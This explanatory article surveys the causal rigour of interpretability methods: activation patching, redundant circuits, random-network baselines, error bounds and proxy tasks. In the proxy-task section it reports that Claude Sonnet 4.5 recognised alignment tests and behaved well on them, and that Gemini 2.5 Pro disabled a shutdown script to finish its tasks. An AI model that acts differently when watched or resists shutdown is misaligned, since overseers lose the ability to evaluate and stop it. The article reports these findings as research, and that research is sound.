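| Counterfactual | On one prompt that tricked the model into complying, what change would have made it refuse? | This change would have made the model refuse this prompt | The same change would work on other prompts |

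### Does the third level matter in a network?

Joshi and colleagues place activation patching, which copies activations from one run into another, at the second level. Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and we ask whether it would have answered "Rome" if layer 5 had taken the activations it takes on "The Colosseum is in". Joshi and colleagues argue that patching only replaces the activations. Pearl's method, as in the example of Joe's exam score, also infers the unobserved circumstances of the actual case and holds them fixed, which requires a structural model.

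This objection is hard to sustain for a question about specific activations, because a trained network is its own structural model and has no unobserved circumstances to infer. Running the Eiffel Tower prompt with the Colosseum activations at layer 5 shows exactly what the network would output with those activations. Joshi and colleagues themselves leave open the question of when patching and counterfactual reasoning coincide in transformers.

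An average effect doesn't show how an intervention changed individual answers. Suppose a model refuses 50 of 100 prompts, and after an intervention it again refuses 50. The average effect is zero, but the intervention may have reversed every answer. Researchers can find out by comparing the two runs for each prompt. If the model samples its words from a probability distribution, they also need to use the same random draws in both runs, because otherwise an answer could change by chance.

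Questions about concepts are harder to answer because they don't specify which activations to change, or to what values. An example is "Would the model have refused if it hadn't taken the request for fiction?" Researchers need an alignment map before they can test such a question by rerunning the model, and the answer can be no more reliable than the map.

### How often does the wording outrun the evidence?

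Joshi and colleagues also ran a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers. Under human oversight, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 rated each claim on the level its method could reach and the level its wording suggested. Training a classifier on activations counted as level 1, and patching or removing activations as level 2. "Predicts" counted as level 1 wording, "mediates" as level 2, and "encodes" or "the circuit" as level 3. A study that patched activations and reported "the circuit" for a task therefore had a gap of one level.

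Of the 185 claims with valid scores, 53.5% (95% confidence interval about 44% to 63%) had wording that readers could take as stronger than the evidence. The gap between wording and evidence was one level for 41.1% of claims and two levels for 12.4%. Such wording was about as common outside abstracts as in them, so limited space doesn't explain it.

The exact share of claims with gaps depends on the rater and the instructions. When seven language models, including Opus 4.5, rated the claims again using fixed instructions, Opus 4.5 found gaps in only 41.9% of them. The researchers measured agreement between the raters with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. They had hoped for more than 0.6, and alpha was 0.66 for the methods and 0.56 for the wording. For the raters' confidence it was only 0.11. Opus 4.5 had been less confident about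 claims with larger gaps in the original ratings, but with so little agreement, this pattern may be specific to that model.

Some of the rules are also debatable. The original figure falls to 47.0% without the gaps that rest only on conventional phrases such as "the circuit". The rules put "encodes" at level 3, but Joshi and colleagues' checklist for other researchers puts it at level 1. The rules also rate "may encode" the same as "encodes". The study therefore measures how easily readers could misunderstand a claim, and Joshi and colleagues warn against citing it as evidence that the findings themselves are untrustworthy.

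### When removing a cause changes nothing

Careful wording doesn't help if the experiment misses a cause. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. An input X is either 0 or 1, two units copy it, and the output is 1 if either unit is on:

A = X,  B = X,  Y = A or B

When X is 1, units A and B are both on. Switching off either one leaves Y at 1 because the other is still on, and Y changes to 0 only when both are switched off. A researcher who removes one unit at a time would conclude that neither matters.

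A cause is *sufficient* if it can produce the effect without the other causes, and *necessary* if the effect disappears without it. Here each unit is sufficient and neither is necessary. If the output required both units, each would be necessary and neither would be sufficient:

| Intervention | Output if Y = A or B | Output if Y = A and B |
|---|---|---|
| X = 1, switch off A | 1 (no change) | 0 |
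| X = 1, switch off both | 0 | 0 |
| X = 0, switch on A | 1 | 0 (no change) |
| X = 0, switch on both | 1 | 1 |

Removing single units finds the causes in the "and" network but misses them in the "or" network, while switching single units on does the reverse. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) therefore recommends both tests.

The problem also arises with graded effects. Suppose a later unit computes min(1, A + B), and A and B are both 0.9. The unit's value is 1, and removing either one lowers it to 0.9. Each seems to contribute only a tenth of the effect, although either could supply nine-tenths alone. A method that discards every component with an effect below 0.2 would discard both.

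Mueller expects such cases to be common because networks are highly redundant, and researchers can often remove large parts of them with little loss. The omissions may also be biased, since networks may encode some kinds of information more redundantly than others. But Mueller acknowledged in 2024 that nobody had demonstrated this kind of simultaneous redundancy in a large language model. When several components have the same effect, their contributions often add up, so removing any one of them still makes a measurable difference.

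Backups are better documented. Some attention heads take over when researchers disable others. In the toy network, suppose B switches on only if X is 1 and A is off. If B only partly replaces A, removing one component at a time will reveal A, and repeating the search with A disabled will reveal B. The first search would find neither if B replaced A completely.

Testing groups of components would help, but there are too many to test them all. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs, and the number of larger groups grows exponentially. Mueller suggests a greedy search, which builds a group one component at a time. However, a search that only removes components can't distinguish A from an irrelevant unit in the "or" network, because removing either one has the same effect.

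If we look only at the output, we can also miss how a network computes its intermediate variables. Mueller borrows an example from the philosopher Ned Hall in which a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker survives because of ducking, and ducks because of the boulder, but would also have survived without the boulder. Similarly, a component might raise one later unit and lower another by the same amount, leaving the output unchanged.

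To explain how a network computes an intermediate variable, researchers need to test what changes that variable. Marks and colleagues found a circuit for continuing numbered lists in which one feature promoted the next item in a sequence but had no incoming connections. Mueller reran their method with this feature's activation as the target instead of the model's output. The new circuit included a chain from features for particular numbers, through features for lists of numbers, to features for increasing sequences.

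Redundancy also undermines the usual test of a circuit. In the "or" network, the circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B} all give the right output when everything outside them is set to zero. Preferring the smallest circuit rules out {A, B}, the only complete one, and leaves a tie between {A} and {B}. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proves that adding interventions on single units to the test leaves only {A, B}. For example, switching on A when X is 0 makes the network output 1, but the circuit {B} predicts 0.

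*Comparing Across Possible Worlds* reports a similar result for a toy network. Several circuits had perfect scores for sufficiency, and several had perfect scores for necessity. One circuit stood out only when the tests also checked whether the rest of the network could produce the behaviour without that circuit. Even then, versions of that circuit with different connections between the same nodes had equal scores.

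### Would a random network give the same result?

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to respond. The analysis tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some appeared active by chance.

Interpretability methods can also find plausible explanations where there is nothing to explain, as with the perfect interchange scores that Sutter and colleagues obtained on untrained models. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes the following test:

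1. Apply the method to the trained network and record its score, such as a classifier's accuracy.
2. Randomise the network's weights, apply the same method and record the new score.
3. Repeat the second step until there are scores for B random networks.
4. Calculate p = (1 + r)/(B + 1), where r is the number of random networks that score at least as high as the trained one.

If 3 of 100 random networks match the trained network, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. If none do, p is about 0.01, the lowest value that 100 random networks allow.

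The paper applied this test to linear classifiers and regressions fitted to activations. In BERT, an older language model from Google, classifiers at every layer could tell positive film reviews from negative ones much better than chance. But none of them did significantly better than classifiers fitted to 100 randomised copies of BERT. For parts of speech, only classifiers at the middle layers did significantly better than those fitted to the randomised copies.

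The third experiment predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160M. The model's word embeddings, the vectors fed into its first layer, accounted for about 45% of the variation. Passing them through randomised layers reduced this to about 38% by the last layer. The trained layers did better than the randomised ones, and the difference was clear by the final layers.

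Despite these results, BERT's activations may contain information about sentiment and grammar, because the words themselves carry much of it and random layers preserve part of what they receive. A classifier that beats guessing shows that the information is present, but measuring what training has added requires a comparison with a randomised network. That comparison covers only the parts of the network that were randomised. The Pythia experiment kept the trained embeddings, so it tested only what the later layers had learned. Even a classifier that beats every random network provides only associational evidence, because nobody has changed the activations.

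### How precise is the measured effect?

Researchers estimate most intervention scores from a sample of inputs and interventions, but they often report a single number without error bounds. Asiaee's method, Certified Interventional Fidelity, supplies the bounds. Researchers first declare which inputs and interventions the claim covers and choose a score between 0 and 1, such as interchange intervention accuracy. If they also fix the number of tests n in advance, the true average lies within

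√(log(2/0.05) / 2n)

of the measured average with at least 95% confidence. For 1,000 tests, the margin is 0.043.

This guarantee fails if researchers check the results as they arrive and stop when they like the number. Asiaee therefore uses *confidence sequences*, whose bounds hold for every sample size at once. A simple version replaces 0.05 in the formula with about 0.03/n². These error allowances add up to 0.05 over all n, but the margin at 1,000 tests grows to 0.095.

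A sharper version uses a hypothetical gambler who starts with $1 and bets against a proposed value for the average. If the value is correct, the bets are fair, and the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20. Researchers can therefore reject a value if the gambler reaches $20 by betting against it. When the scores vary little, they can reject wrong values quickly.

Asiaee tried this on a network that recognises handwritten digits and on simplified versions that keep 256 of the 512 units in one layer. When each retained unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, the best simplified version matched the original network on 99.0% of interventions. The betting method needed 64 tests to establish a match rate of at least 90%, compared with 1,141 for the simple method. Concentrating the tests on suspected failures, and weighting the results to correct for the uneven sampling, helped to find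 failures but raised the number of tests needed from 64 to 131.

When each unit had a 50% chance of being swapped, the same simplified network matched on only 68.9% of interventions. A fidelity score therefore means little unless researchers specify the interventions used to measure it.

Asiaee also tested circuits of 3 to 13 attention heads for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. Each test copied the circuit's activations from a normal prompt into an altered one. If g is the model's preference for the right name, the score is

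(g_patched − g_altered) / (g_normal − g_altered),

limited to values between 0 and 1. All the circuits recovered 96–97% of the normal behaviour on average. Establishing a recovery of at least 90% took 110 tests for the smallest circuit and 102 for the largest.

But these are tests of sufficiency. In the "or" network, copying A from a run with X = 1 into a run with X = 0 also recovers 100% of the behaviour, and estimating that figure more precisely would never reveal B. Asiaee acknowledges that the method addresses how to estimate a score, but not whether the explanation captures the network's causal structure.

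### Is success on a task enough?

Some researchers think interpretability can do without most of these claims. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind explained why they had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. They now judge their work by *proxy tasks*, objective tests on current models that stand in for a real goal, such as checking whether future models are safe.

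The main example is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed a 0% rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests but had become good at recognising tests and behaving well on them. When researchers at Anthropic subtracted a direction associated with this recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. They had derived the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better. The researchers got this result without understanding much of the underlying mechanism.

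If subtracting a direction makes a model misbehave more, that is evidence at Pearl's second level, intervention. Showing that the model misbehaved *because* it no longer recognised the tests takes more evidence, since subtracting a direction can have side effects. Nanda and colleagues call ruling out these side effects a core difficulty. One check is to subtract random directions of the same length and see whether misbehaviour rises as much.

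Joshi and colleagues object that success on a proxy task may not carry over to new inputs. Such success supports a conclusion about the real goal only if it rules out internal explanations that would produce success on the proxy but failure on the goal. Nanda and colleagues themselves give the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now". It could do very well on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds that results that look useful need random baselines and error bounds, as other results do.

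The pragmatists can reply that proxy tasks also expose such failures. The Google DeepMind team expected classifiers built on SAE features to work better on unfamiliar data, but in tests they mostly didn't. Months of reducing reconstruction error had not answered that question. Joshi and colleagues treat similar failures as a problem of identifiability, because the training data didn't determine which features would generalise. Their approach can help researchers anticipate failures, but its guarantees depend on assumptions that would still have to be tested on real models.

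In practice, the two sides recommend many of the same experiments. Nanda and colleagues advise testing on different kinds of data, and they count any falsifiable prediction as a proxy task. For example, if one direction mediates refusal, removing it should make the model comply with harmful requests. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* also describes an experiment that required no access to activations. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a shutdown script so that it could finish its maths problems, and its written reasoning suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown came first, it always complied. Changing the prompt was an intervention, and it supported a claim about what caused the behaviour without identifying any internal mechanism.

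The pragmatic view has no general way to tell when a proxy has stopped tracking the real goal, as Amer (2026) argues in *Balancing Rigor and Utility*. A 2026 Anthropic experiment shows how a proxy can fail in this way. AI agents read transcripts of a model's behaviour and predicted whether a proposed change would alter that behaviour. Some agents could also use one of three tools for examining the model's activations. Each tool had helped agents or people audit specially trained models in earlier exercises, but none improved on predictions made from the transcript alone.

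A causal claim about one experiment needs less evidence than a prediction about other models. If subtracting a direction from a model's activations raised measured misalignment from 0% to 8%, the experiment itself is almost enough to support the claim that it did so. Predicting that subtracting such a direction will reveal misalignment in the next model requires tests on several models, or evidence that the next model recognises tests in the same way as the one tested.
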